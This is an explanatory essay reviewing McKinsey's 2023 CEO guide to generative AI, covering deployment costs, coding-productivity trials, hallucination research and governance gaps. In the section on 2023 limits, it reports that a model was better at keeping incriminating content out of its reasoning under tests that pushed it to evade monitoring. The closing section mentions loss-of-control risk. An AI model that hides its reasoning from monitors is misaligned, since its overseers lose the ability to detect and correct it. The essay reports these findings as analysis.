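# Michael Chui and McKinsey's "What Every CEO Should Know About Generative AI" (2023)

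## What is the guide, and how does it explain foundation models?

In May 2023, the management consultancy McKinsey & Company published *What every CEO should know about generative AI*, a 17-page guide to AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or code. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such software to the general public, at the end of November 2022. The guide opens with a primer on the technology, including a short list of risks, then describes four example deployments and ends with advice on the chief executive's role.

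The guide lists its seven authors alphabetically, so Michael Chui's name coming first is not evidence that he wrote the most. Chui was then a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm. Roger Roberts was a partner and Tanya Rodchenko an associate partner. Alex Singla, Alex Sukharevsky, Lareina Yee and Delphine Zurkiya were senior partners. According to *What CEOs need to know about gen AI*, a McKinsey web page promoting the guide, the text represents the views of the McKinsey Technology Council, which follows new technologies for the firm, and QuantumBlack, the firm's AI consulting business.

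Chui is now a senior fellow at QuantumBlack. According to McKinsey's profile page, *Michael Chui*, he has a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from Indiana University, wrote his dissertation on how people use web search engines, and was the first chief information officer of the city of Bloomington, Indiana. He also consulted for technology, media and telecoms companies before leading McKinsey's research on AI and automation.

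McKinsey's promotional page introduces the guide with the estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion of value a year. That estimate comes from *The economic potential of generative AI*, a separate McKinsey report that appeared a month after the guide, and is not in the guide itself. Gordon and Murray (2023) covered the report for Fortune on 14 June 2023, the day of its release, in *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy*.

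### How the authors explain the technology

The primer starts with the foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on broad data and that can then serve many tasks, either as it is or after adaptation. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Chui had already helped introduce foundation models to business readers in *Generative AI is here* (Roberts, Yee and Chui, 2023).

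Foundation models learn from unstructured data, such as web pages, photographs and recordings, which have no natural rows and columns. Older business software mostly learned from tables, such as a list of customers with a column showing who had cancelled. A foundation model trained mainly on text is called a large language model. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was trained on about 45 terabytes of text, according to McKinsey's April 2023 article *Exploring opportunities in the generative AI value chain*.

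The guide next mentions the transformer, the type of neural network that the T in GPT stands for, but doesn't explain how it works. The April article describes attention, the mechanism the network uses to calculate how much each word in a passage bears on the others. In the sentence "The cat sat on the mat, which was blue", attention lets the model connect "blue" with the mat rather than the cat.

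The authors write that the model picks up patterns and relationships from all this text, and that these enable it to predict the next word in a sentence. This is broadly right, but it puts the steps in an odd order, because the model learns the patterns by predicting the next token. The developer hides the continuation of a passage, the model predicts it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the true continuation more probable. Patterns build up in the model because they improve its predictions. When the finished model answers a question, it produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

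The blogger ndurner, who recommended the guide to friends and family, praised it for avoiding the tired line that ChatGPT "just predicts the next word". The praise is fair, because even in 2023 developers followed the first stage of training with a second, in which people rated a model's answers and the ratings shaped its behaviour. The guide mentions this only in passing. The second stage has since grown much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Current models still produce their output token by token, but an executive who learned only the next-word account would badly underestimate them.

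The last part of the guide's explanation, that one foundation model can do many jobs, matters most for a business and is still accurate. Earlier AI models usually did one job, such as predicting which customers would leave. In the guide's examples, one foundation model can summarise a 20,000-word technical report on quantum computing, draft a market strategy for a tree-trimming firm and suggest recipes for whatever is in the refrigerator. A company can therefore apply the same model to several use cases, or specific tasks. If a task requires more knowledge of the business, the company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised data set.

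### Five functions, one of them borrowed

The authors sort what the technology can do for an organisation into five functions, with examples of each:

- **Classify:** a fraud analyst gives the tool transaction descriptions and customer documents and asks which transactions look fraudulent.
- **Edit:** a copywriter has it correct an article's grammar and match a client's brand voice.
- **Summarise:** a production assistant turns hours of event footage into a highlights video.
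- **Answer questions:** factory staff ask a "virtual expert" about operating procedures.
- **Draft:** a software developer asks for new code, or a marketing manager for several versions of a campaign message.

Classification doesn't fit well in this list. Banks were using machine learning to screen transactions for fraud long before ChatGPT, and the screening produces a label, which is hardly new content. McKinsey's own April article had defined generative AI more narrowly, as AI that creates content, whereas traditional AI can only describe, predict or prescribe based on existing content. The May guide in effect counts any use of a foundation model as generative AI.

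The wider definition is technically defensible, because a language model asked to sort complaints produces its answer as text. It can also do the job without a purpose-built training set, which is a real saving. But the definition counts work that companies already did with older tools as part of the market for generative AI, which makes that market look larger than the technology's novelty warrants. An executive weighing the fraud example needs to know whether a language model beats the system the bank already has, and the guide doesn't compare the two. A few paragraphs later, it describes generative AI as unsuited to analysing large tables directly, which is a reason to doubt that a language model would do better, since transaction records are mostly large tables.

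### Who supplies what

The guide also briefly describes the industry as a value chain of six layers. The scheme comes from the April article, which explains the layers in more detail.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who was there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel | Nvidia and Google as designers; TSMC of Taiwan as maker of nearly all of them |
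| Cloud platforms | Rented use of those chips | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Foundation models | The trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 |
| Model hubs and MLOps (machine learning operations) | Access to models, and tools to adapt and run them | Hugging Face, Amazon |
| Applications | Products for a specific task | Jasper for marketing text, Harvey for legal questions |
| Services | Specialist help with adoption | Consultancies, McKinsey included |

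Most companies use foundation models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model someone else runs and receive its answers. Few would build their own. McKinsey put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4 million to $12 million and saw the best opportunities in applications, especially those a company fine-tunes on data nobody else has.

Given that advice, it is strange that McKinsey's scheme includes data in the foundation-model layer instead of giving it a layer of its own. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Who Profits the Most From Generative AI?* treats training data as a separate element and notes that GPT-3's training set included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with material from sites such as the New York Times and Reddit. A reader of McKinsey's chart sees whom to pay for chips and cloud time, but could miss that publishers and authors also supplied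 data and might want payment for it.

### Enhancing work, and what that leaves out

"What Every CEO Should Know About Generative AI" states early on that generative AI can automate work as well as augment it, but focuses on how it enhances work rather than how it replaces people. In nearly all of the examples, an employee is in charge of the tool. The exception is a consumer who asks a chatbot how to assemble a piece of furniture, and this example leaves out the call-centre worker who used to answer that question.

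The guide leaves out the replacement of workers, although McKinsey had material on the subject. Chui's publications include *Jobs lost, jobs gained* from 2017 and *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, which came out two months after the guide. The omission was an editorial choice, and it makes the business case incomplete. Faster staff do not by themselves raise EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), the measure of profit in McKinsey's surveys. The company has to sell more, charge more or spend less, and for office work that last option largely means spending less on wages. The guide also doesn't cover which jobs might shrink, how to retrain the people in them, or what a chief executive should tell the workforce.

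So far the cuts have been smaller than companies expected. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people that Chui co-wrote, found that 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected that. About two-thirds reported little or no change. These are managers' and staff's impressions of their own employers more than head counts, but a survey from outside McKinsey had a similar result. S&P Global found that the share of firms reporting AI-related job losses exceeded the share reporting gains by 5 percentage points. "Enhance" was a reasonable description of the first three years for most employers, but that may change, since 39% of the McKinsey respondents now expect a decline in the coming year.

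The tools have also changed since 2023, when Chui and colleagues mentioned software that could take small actions, such as sending out notes after a meeting. Companies now use AI agents, which are systems built on a foundation model that plan and carry out several steps on their own. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more said they were scaling agents. Whether an agent helps an employee or does the employee's job depends heavily on workflow redesign, meaning how far the company changes a whole process because of AI instead of adding AI to one step.

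### Which of the 2023 limits still hold?

The guide lists four weaknesses of foundation models. They hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. They do not always give their sources or reasoning. They also cannot directly analyse large amounts of tabular data or solve advanced numerical optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest set of routes for a fleet of lorries.

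Hallucination has become rarer but still happens. OpenAI reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Models that can search the web now answer nearly all simple questions with a single short answer correctly. GPT-5 scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of such questions, roughly 3% of which are thought to be faulty.

Models do much worse on harder questions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran 950 multi-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and coding, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then fetched and read the sources. The best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. The 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday office use, because newer models have come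 out since and the questions were chosen to cover obscure material. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, but the gap between this result and the near-perfect scores on easy questions is too wide for judging error to explain.

*PhantomBench* (2026) summarises research that traces hallucination to training procedures which encourage a model to answer when it is unsure, and finds the problem concentrated in facts that seldom appear in the training data. Facts about a company's own contracts and product codes are among the rarest. The test firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and found that the models that knew most were not the ones that guessed least. The lowest guessing rate in its ranking was 28% in November 2025 and 17% by April 2026. None of these percentages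 can be substituted for another, because each has a different denominator.

A low average hallucination rate is also only partly reassuring. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), an overview of the successive OpenAI models, points out that a model can hallucinate less overall and still give different answers when someone rewords the question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. The guide's advice to keep human oversight wherever errors can do harm therefore still holds. This is usually called keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person checks or approves the output before it takes effect.

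The guide is out of date on missing sources, though sourcing is still a problem. Models with web search routinely cite what they find. Companies can do something similar with their own files using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. But Fan and colleagues found that a model may cite a real and suitable source for details the source does not contain. One model described SimpleQA as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time. A false claim with a genuine reference is arguably harder to catch than one with no reference, because the checker has to read the source.

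A model's written chain of reasoning also may not be a full record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in that chain and less likely to include incriminating information there, though most of this evidence comes from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring.

The two numerical limits mostly no longer apply, because a model doesn't have to do the calculations "directly". A language model that reads a million-row table token by token will still lose track of the data. But one that can write and run code can write a short program to load the table and compute the totals, or set out the lorry problem in the form that a standard optimisation program requires, and then read off the result. Ordinary software does the arithmetic, which it is good at.

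The program may still be wrong. It may run without errors but answer a slightly different question from the one the manager asked, for example by leaving out the drivers' rest hours. It may also call on software that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 coding outputs each and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named were invented. None of the five beat the best model of 2024, at 3.59%, though the lowest came practically level with it. Several of the five were small or inexpensive models. An invented package usually fails to install, and an agent that runs its own code will detect the failure and try again. The danger comes when an attacker has guessed the package's name and registered it first, because the package then installs.

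## How does the guide tell companies to deploy generative AI?

"What Every CEO Should Know About Generative AI" explains deployment through four examples, in order of rising cost. A company buys a coding tool, a bank builds a document assistant on someone else's model, a service company fine-tunes a chatbot, and a drug company trains a model from scratch. According to a footnote, the examples are composites, so no single company got the results described. The benefits, such as analysis that takes hours instead of days, are therefore what McKinsey thought possible rather than evidence of what happened. The examples are more useful for learning about method, staffing and cost.

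### Four routes, from a subscription to a new model

In the guide's cheapest example, a company is short of software engineers and has a backlog of bug fixes and feature requests. It buys a tool that works inside the program its engineers already use. An engineer describes what the code should do, the tool offers several versions, and the engineer picks one, corrects it and inserts it. The company supplies no data, needs almost no extra computing, and has to change only its workflows and policies. A small team from several departments chooses the supplier and watches for security and copyright problems.

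In one of the guide's examples, a bank wants to help its relationship managers, who look after corporate clients and spend days reading annual reports and transcripts of earnings calls. It builds an assistant that answers questions about these documents, using a foundation model through an API. Most of the money goes on the software around the model, meaning the interface, the links to the bank's systems and the compliance controls. The project needs a data scientist, a machine learning or data engineer, a designer and a front-end developer. The managers learn how to phrase their questions, and the bank sets up a procedure for checking the answers, as it would check a junior analyst's work.

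The service company works in a field with its own vocabulary, such as law or medicine. It fine-tunes a conversational model on its best customer chats and on questions and answers from its sector. Employees try the bot first and rate its suggestions. The bot then suggests replies to service staff, later answers customers under human oversight, and works largely on its own once managers trust it. The project needs specialists who run data systems and models, with help from product managers, designers, lawyers and the service staff.

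The drug company trains its own model because no existing one suits its millions of microscope images of cells. The model learns from these images and from ordinary photographs, and predicts which drug candidates are worth testing next. The company needs machine learning experts with doctorates, many graphics processors and a major infrastructure upgrade. It also has to clean the images, convert them to one format and test the finished model rigorously.

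The guide gives a price only for the coding tool. It expresses the last two costs as multiples of the API project's cost, which it does not state. The table assumes that the API project costs $500,000.

| Route | Cost according to the guide | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | $10–30 per user a month | $60,000–180,000 a year for 500 engineers |
| Assistant on an API | No figure | $500,000 (assumed) |
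| Fine-tuned bot | 2–3 times the API project in the text, about 2 in the summary table | $1 million–1.5 million |
| Model from scratch | 10–20 times the API project | $5 million–10 million |

The first row shows a recurring fee. The other rows show building costs, which don't include maintenance or charges for the API or the cloud. The coding tool's price hardly matters. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a $30 monthly subscription pays for itself once it saves 18 minutes a month.

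The last row looks too low. McKinsey's *Technology’s generational moment with generative AI*, a follow-up for technology chiefs, puts the cost of building a foundation model at "tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars". To reach $100 million with the May multiplier, the API project would have to cost $5 million to $10 million, which is a lot for a team of four. A specialised image model can be much smaller than a general language model, so $10 million is plausible. But an executive who budgeted from the multiplier could be wrong by a factor of ten.

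### Do coding tools speed up engineers by 50 percent?

The guide cites McKinsey research that coding tools can speed up code generation "by as much as 50 percent". This is apparently the experiment described a month later in *Unleashing developer productivity with generative AI* (Deniz, Gnanasambandam and colleagues, 2023). More than 40 McKinsey developers did routine tasks over several weeks, each doing half of them with two AI tools and half without, and recorded their own start times, finish times and breaks. The tools cut the time for documenting code by 45–50%, for writing new code by 35–45% and for restructuring old code by 20–30%. On tasks that the developers found highly complex, the tools saved less than 10% of the time.

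So the 50% figure applies to documentation, not code generation. It is also unclear whether a 50% "speed up" means halving the time a task takes, which doubles the speed, or working 1.5 times as fast, which saves only a third of the time. McKinsey's *A coding boost from AI*, a chart of the same results, labels them as shares of task time saved. The measured saving on new code is equivalent to working about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, so the guide's figure is slightly too high as a time saving and, if anything, cautious as a gain in speed.

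Either way, the gain applies only to the hours an engineer spends coding. Suppose that is 40% of a 40-hour week, or 16 hours. If the tool halves the time, the engineer saves eight hours, or 20% of the week. If it makes coding 1.5 times as fast, the engineer saves five hours and 20 minutes, or 13%. An engineer who spends the saved time on the same mix of work gets 25% more done in the first case and 15% more in the second. "As much as 50 percent" is therefore at most 25% over the whole week, and even that assumes the routine test tasks resemble the real job.

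*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the guide's example. It combines randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested GitHub Copilot as it existed in 2022 and 2023, almost exactly the product the guide describes. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (pieces of finished code submitted for review) a week. That is very near the 25% above, but partly by luck, because the standard error of 10.3 points leaves a range of roughly 6% to 46%.

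The 26% also applies only to developers who used the tool, and 30–40% never tried it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. If two-thirds of a company's 500 engineers use their subscriptions, the average gain across all 500 is closer to 17%. The evidence on code quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, while at Accenture more attempts to compile the code failed.

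Google's engineers gained about as much on a harder task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues had 96 of them do one complex assignment and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error. That is more than twice the time saving McKinsey found on complex work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) later found an effect in the opposite direction. In this trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

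METR now considers that result largely out of date. In August 2025 it started a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) published the raw estimates. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are also consistent with no effect. The true gain is probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that recent models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

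The 2025 slowdown therefore gives companies little reason to avoid buying a coding tool today, though it is still a good reason not to judge the tool by engineers' own estimates of the time it saves them.

Newer tools produce far more code than the one in the guide. MIT Sloan describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. The increase reached 140% when developers added agents that write code alongside them, and 180% when they added agents that work unattended. Higher coding productivity did not mean more products. The calculation for the 40% coder still applies, since somebody has to decide what to build, review it and release it.

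### Do experienced engineers gain most?

The guide reports that more experienced engineers seem to benefit most and that inexperienced ones sometimes do worse with the tools. This agrees with the experiment by Deniz and colleagues, in which developers with less than a year's experience took 7–10% longer on some tasks. McKinsey later added that highly skilled developers gained up to 50–80%.

The larger trials lean the other way. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that developers with shorter tenure raised their output by 27–39%, depending on the measure, and those with longer tenure by 8–13%. The difference was not statistically significant. The finding also isn't a direct contradiction, because "short tenure" meant less time at the company than the median, which was between two and four years, so a newly hired veteran would count. A first-year programmer may well struggle to spot bad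 code while a colleague with two years' practice does not.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a study at one company, also found larger gains for junior engineers. Among the heaviest users, juniors gained 77% and seniors 44%. But the engineers chose how much to use the tool, and keen users probably differ from reluctant ones in ways that the study's matching on earlier performance can't remove. These figures deserve much less weight than the results of the randomised trials.

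Experience may matter more with agents. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, weekly code merges rose 39% once the agent became the default. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas less experienced workers had accepted more code from autocomplete. LeadDev adds that experienced developers more often asked the agent to explain or plan. Accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean getting more done, but knowing the field does seem to help in directing an agent and judging its work.

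McKinsey based staffing advice on its answer to this question. In the follow-up, it wrote of the "decreasing value of inexperienced engineers" and recommended moving from a pyramid, with most staff at the bottom, to a diamond, with most in the middle. A result from some of about 40 developers was very weak evidence for that advice.

### Customer service: a test of advice to staff, not of a bot

The best evidence on the guide's third example comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which appeared a few weeks before the guide. The researchers studied 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with their software. An AI firm had fine-tuned a GPT model on past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether a top performer had handled them. The tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced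 it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not.

The tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best gained little speed and their quality slipped slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The model had probably learned the habits of top performers and passed them on. Agents also kept some of the gain when the tool was down, so they had apparently learned from it.

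This supports the middle stage of the guide's plan, where the model advises staff, but not the final stage, where the bot answers most customers largely by itself. The 15% figure doesn't measure how many customers such a bot would satisfy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the largest gains on relatively rare problems. A company that gives the bot the routine questions and leaves staff to handle unusual ones without AI help may be removing that help where it is most useful.

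*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. AI improved interactions with customers but did not help resolve their problems, and it disrupted the work of the top agents. Companies therefore need to count solved problems as well as follow the guide's advice to monitor customer satisfaction. They might also let their best agents turn the tool off.

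### The missing route: retrieval

The guide never names retrieval-augmented generation, now a common way to use company data without fine-tuning the model's weights. The software splits the company's documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts the user's question into an embedding, then gives the model the passages with the most similar embeddings. When a price or policy changes, the company replaces the document, and the next answer can use the new version.

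The omission makes the choice look starker than it was. An executive who wants a model to use internal knowledge reads about an API project and then about fine-tuning at two to three times the cost. Fine-tuning is a good way to teach a model a tone, a format or a specialised vocabulary, but a poor way to teach it facts that change. The guide's customer-service bot has access to all the company's data on a customer, including earlier conversations. Fine-tuning alone can't provide this, because a model trained last month has no information about yesterday's order. Some software has to look up the order and pass it to the model.

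The bank's assistant also comes close to retrieval, since it answers questions from documents it is given, but the guide does not present this as a general method. McKinsey named the technique in its follow-up for technology chiefs and described databases of embeddings as an emerging way to connect models to company data.

The follow-up also sorted companies into three types:

- **Takers** use a public model through a chat window or an API, with little or no customisation.
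- **Shapers** connect a model to their own data and systems, or fine-tune it.
- **Makers** build a foundation model.

The company with the coding tool is a taker, and the drug company is a maker. The bank and the service company are both shapers. Grouping them hides the difference in their costs but lets the category include retrieval. McKinsey used the labels again in a 2024 page, *The takers, shapers, and makers of gen AI*. The practical advice for most companies was to be a taker for ordinary tasks and a shaper where their own data give them an advantage. That advice has held up better than the four-step ladder.

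### Organising the company

"What Every CEO Should Know About Generative AI" advises chief executives to bring together leaders from data science, engineering, law, cybersecurity, marketing, design and other functions. It rightly argues that one model can serve many departments, so it is wasteful for each to choose, connect and secure its own. In the follow-up, McKinsey went further and proposed a permanent platform team to supply approved models to the rest of the company.

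This group should rethink whole business domains, such as a retailer's marketing, rather than scatter use cases across the company. Pralong (2026), who leads McKinsey's transformation practice, explains why in the Fortune article *McKinsey senior partner*. A bank that uses AI to read documents for small-business loans might save two days, but the customer may hardly notice if the application still waits for sales, credit, compliance and operations in turn. Pralong also warns against generalising from the customer-support study and the developer trials, because both added AI to work that people could already measure and correct. Call centres had queues and tracked outcomes, and software teams had tests and code review.

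This is good advice, but the guide's examples don't follow it, because each is a single use case. In the bank example, relationship managers get through an annual report sooner, but the guide describes no change in what the bank does next.

"What Every CEO Should Know About Generative AI" warns that companies without ready access to their own data will be unable to fine-tune models for the more valuable uses. The warning applies equally to retrieval, which can only find data that somebody has stored, labelled and kept current. For an early showcase project, or "lighthouse", the guide suggests a virtual expert that gives frontline staff answers from the company's own knowledge, so that the company can build enthusiasm and find mistakes before customers do. This is a sensible first project, but it also depends on accessible data, because retrieval is the obvious way to build it.

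The guide also recommends working with a range of technology partners and not depending on any one of them. It doesn't explain how the dependence arises. A company that fine-tunes a model through a supplier's API usually can't move that model to another supplier, so it has to repeat the fine-tuning if it switches. With retrieval, the company can keep control of the documents and the search software, and a new model can read the same passages, although staff will need to repeat their tests.

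Finally, the guide calls for training both technical specialists and the wider workforce. It is less clear how much training is necessary. The support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had only one three-hour training session in the tool, and their productivity still rose. Cui and colleagues found that Accenture's developers, who had a training session and encouragement from their managers to use Copilot, took it up faster than Microsoft's developers, who had only an email. Even so, adoption levelled off at a little over 60%.

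## How does the guide treat risk and governance?

A sidebar in the guide's primer explains eight risks in a few sentences each. It doesn't group them, but it helps to group them by who is harmed first when something goes wrong.

| Who bears the harm first | Risk | The guide's concern |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Intellectual property | Training data or outputs may infringe copyrights, trademarks or patents |
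| The company | Security | Attackers can use AI to speed up cyberattacks, or trick a model into harmful output |
| The company | Explainability | It is hard to explain how a network with billions of weights arrives at an answer |
| The company | Reliability | A model can give different answers to the same prompt |
| Customers | Fairness | Poor training data or engineers' decisions can make a model biased |
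| Customers | Privacy | Personal details that users type in may turn up in outputs |
| Workers | Organisational impact | The effect on some groups and local communities may be disproportionately bad |
| Society | Social and environmental impact | Training models emits carbon dioxide, among other harms |

The grouping of risks is rough. A copyright claim costs the company money, but the writer whose book went into the training data also has a grievance. The guide also lists disinformation, deepfakes and hate speech under privacy, although much of the harm they cause falls on people who have never dealt with the company.

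The guide's recommendations mostly protect the company. It advises executives to reduce risks so that they comply with regulation, protect the business and earn consumers' trust, and to follow new rules on data and intellectual property to avoid liability. Customers benefit from some of this advice, since a company that fears a privacy lawsuit will take more care of their data. The guide also recommends training for workers. It identifies harms to local communities and the climate but doesn't recommend any way to address them.

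Sukharevsky, who co-wrote the guide, made a similar complaint about companies in 2023. He wrote that just over 20% of them had risk policies for generative AI, that these policies mostly protected the company's own information, and that companies saw the risk too narrowly.

McKinsey has since lowered its expectations of explainability. In *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk*, its staff accept that detailed explanations aren't always possible with foundation models, and suggest focusing on the quality of the inputs and the accuracy and fairness of the outputs. This approach works for marketing copy but less well for a rejected loan applicant, because an accuracy rate doesn't tell the applicant what to correct.

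### Where do the 315 tons of carbon dioxide come from?

The sidebar gives one measurement of harm, an estimate that training a single large language model can emit about 315 tons of carbon dioxide. The figure comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They multiplied the power a model's hardware draws by the training time, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the total to emissions using the average emissions rate for American electricity.

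By this method, one training run of Transformer (big), a translation model with 213 million weights, emitted 192 pounds. The guide's figure matches the 626,155 pounds, or 313 US tons, in a different row of the same table. That row describes a neural architecture search, in which a program tries a very large number of model designs to find a better one. The search used an estimated amount of computing equal to about 3,260 training runs of the single model. The guide therefore presents the emissions of an entire search as those of training one model.

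The difference between 313 and 315 may be a clue to how this happened. News reports had restated the estimate as the lifetime emissions of five cars. Strubell and colleagues put one car's lifetime emissions at 126,000 pounds, so five cars' emissions come to exactly 315 US tons.

The estimate for the search was also too high, by a factor of 88. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues corrected it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), two years before the guide came out. They explained that the original researchers had tested candidate designs on a small substitute task, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training. The search also ran on efficient Google hardware, and it emitted 3.2 metric tons. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google and had an interest in reporting a low number, but they also had the measurements.

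The guide's emissions figure is wrong for what its source measured, but it is also too low for the large language models its readers were about to use. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's training emissions at 552 metric tons, nearly twice the guide's figure and about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), by Luccioni, Gamazaychikov, Strubell and colleagues, cites developers' own reports of about 1,248 tons for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tons for Meta's Llama 3 family. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) adds that the later stages of training and the generation of training data have a substantial and growing environmental impact, which developers should also report.

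It is also not much use to a chief executive. A company that buys access to a model has no say in how the developer trains it, but it does choose which model to use and how often. Luccioni and colleagues found that 1,000 queries used between 0.06 watt-hours on a tiny model and 3,426 on a large one. The tiny model can't do the large one's work, but the guide could have advised companies to use the smallest model that does the job well, which would cut both emissions and bills.

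### Marketing drafts or automatic emails?

In the guide, governance starts with a cross-functional group that the chief executive brings together. The group sets ethical principles, studies the risks of each use case, and picks early projects that fit the company's risk tolerance. It also keeps a human in the loop where mistakes matter and follows changes in regulation.

The guide gives the example of a retailer choosing between a tool that writes first drafts of marketing material for employees to check and one that writes highly personalised emails and sends them automatically. The second is worth somewhat more, but the guide suggests starting with the first because it is less risky.

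The reasoning is sound, because an employee can read a single draft before it goes to a million customers but couldn't read a million different emails. The personalised tool also needs customers' data, which raises the privacy risk, and it may offer some groups of customers worse deals than others without anyone noticing.

But the answer depends on numbers that the guide doesn't tell CEOs to estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the automatic tool would earn $1 million a year and the drafting tool $800,000. The automatic tool sends ten million emails, and each seriously wrong one costs the retailer $100 in refunds and lost business. The automatic tool loses its $200,000 advantage at 2,000 bad emails, or one in 5,000. At one in 20,000 it is clearly the better investment, and at one in 1,000 it earns nothing. The retailer can't know the error rate without a trial.

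This calculation also includes only the retailer's losses. An email congratulating a customer on a pregnancy that has ended may cost the company nothing if the customer is too upset to complain. A risk assessment that protected customers would still have to count that email.

An intermediate option would be for the model to write 50 versions of an email, an employee to approve them, and ordinary software to choose one for each customer. That would keep some of the personalisation and all of the checking, though the retailer would still have to test whether the software chose fairly.

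### What the method leaves undecided

The guide has no scale for measuring risk, so two departments could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. Assessing risk one use case at a time also misses dangers that don't come from the company's own projects, such as a criminal cloning its finance director's voice. In a later article, McKinsey sorted generative AI risks into eight categories and found that half apply to every organisation, whether or not it deploys the technology.

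The guide also leaves unclear who may stop a project. The same group looks for valuable uses and judges their risks, and its members may be reluctant to block a project they proposed. The chief executive could give one person a veto or require a named executive to approve each launch in writing, but the guide recommends neither.

The guide's largest gap is that it gives no test for when a company can safely reduce human review. In its customer-service example, the company automates more once its leaders are "completely confident" in the bot. One simple test is for staff to check 300 randomly chosen replies. If they find no serious error, the company can be about 95% sure that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%. For a bot that handles 50,000 chats a month, that still allows up to 500 serious errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, staff would have to check about 3,000 replies without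 finding a serious error. They would also need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

A trial that asks each question only once can still be misleading. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model got every variant right on every repeated try. So the reliability problem in the guide's sidebar persists in models far better than those of 2023.

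The result probably overstates the problem for a typical text chatbot. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. It is still a good idea for a company running its own trial to ask the same question several times, in several wordings, before removing the reviewer.

Some decisions may always need a human reviewer, however low the error rate. *Leading your organization to responsible AI*, another McKinsey article, describes a European financial firm that let AI recommend new services to clients but always kept a human in the loop when advising people who were financially vulnerable or recently bereaved. This rule is better than "completely confident" because employees can apply it without guessing how leadership feels about the technology, and because it is based on which customers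 could be harmed.

### Risks the guide leaves out

The sidebar omits loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can't correct or stop. It also omits catastrophic misuse beyond cyberattacks and disinformation, such as help with making a biological weapon. The authors almost certainly knew about the debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published a widely reported open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and gave loss of control as a reason.

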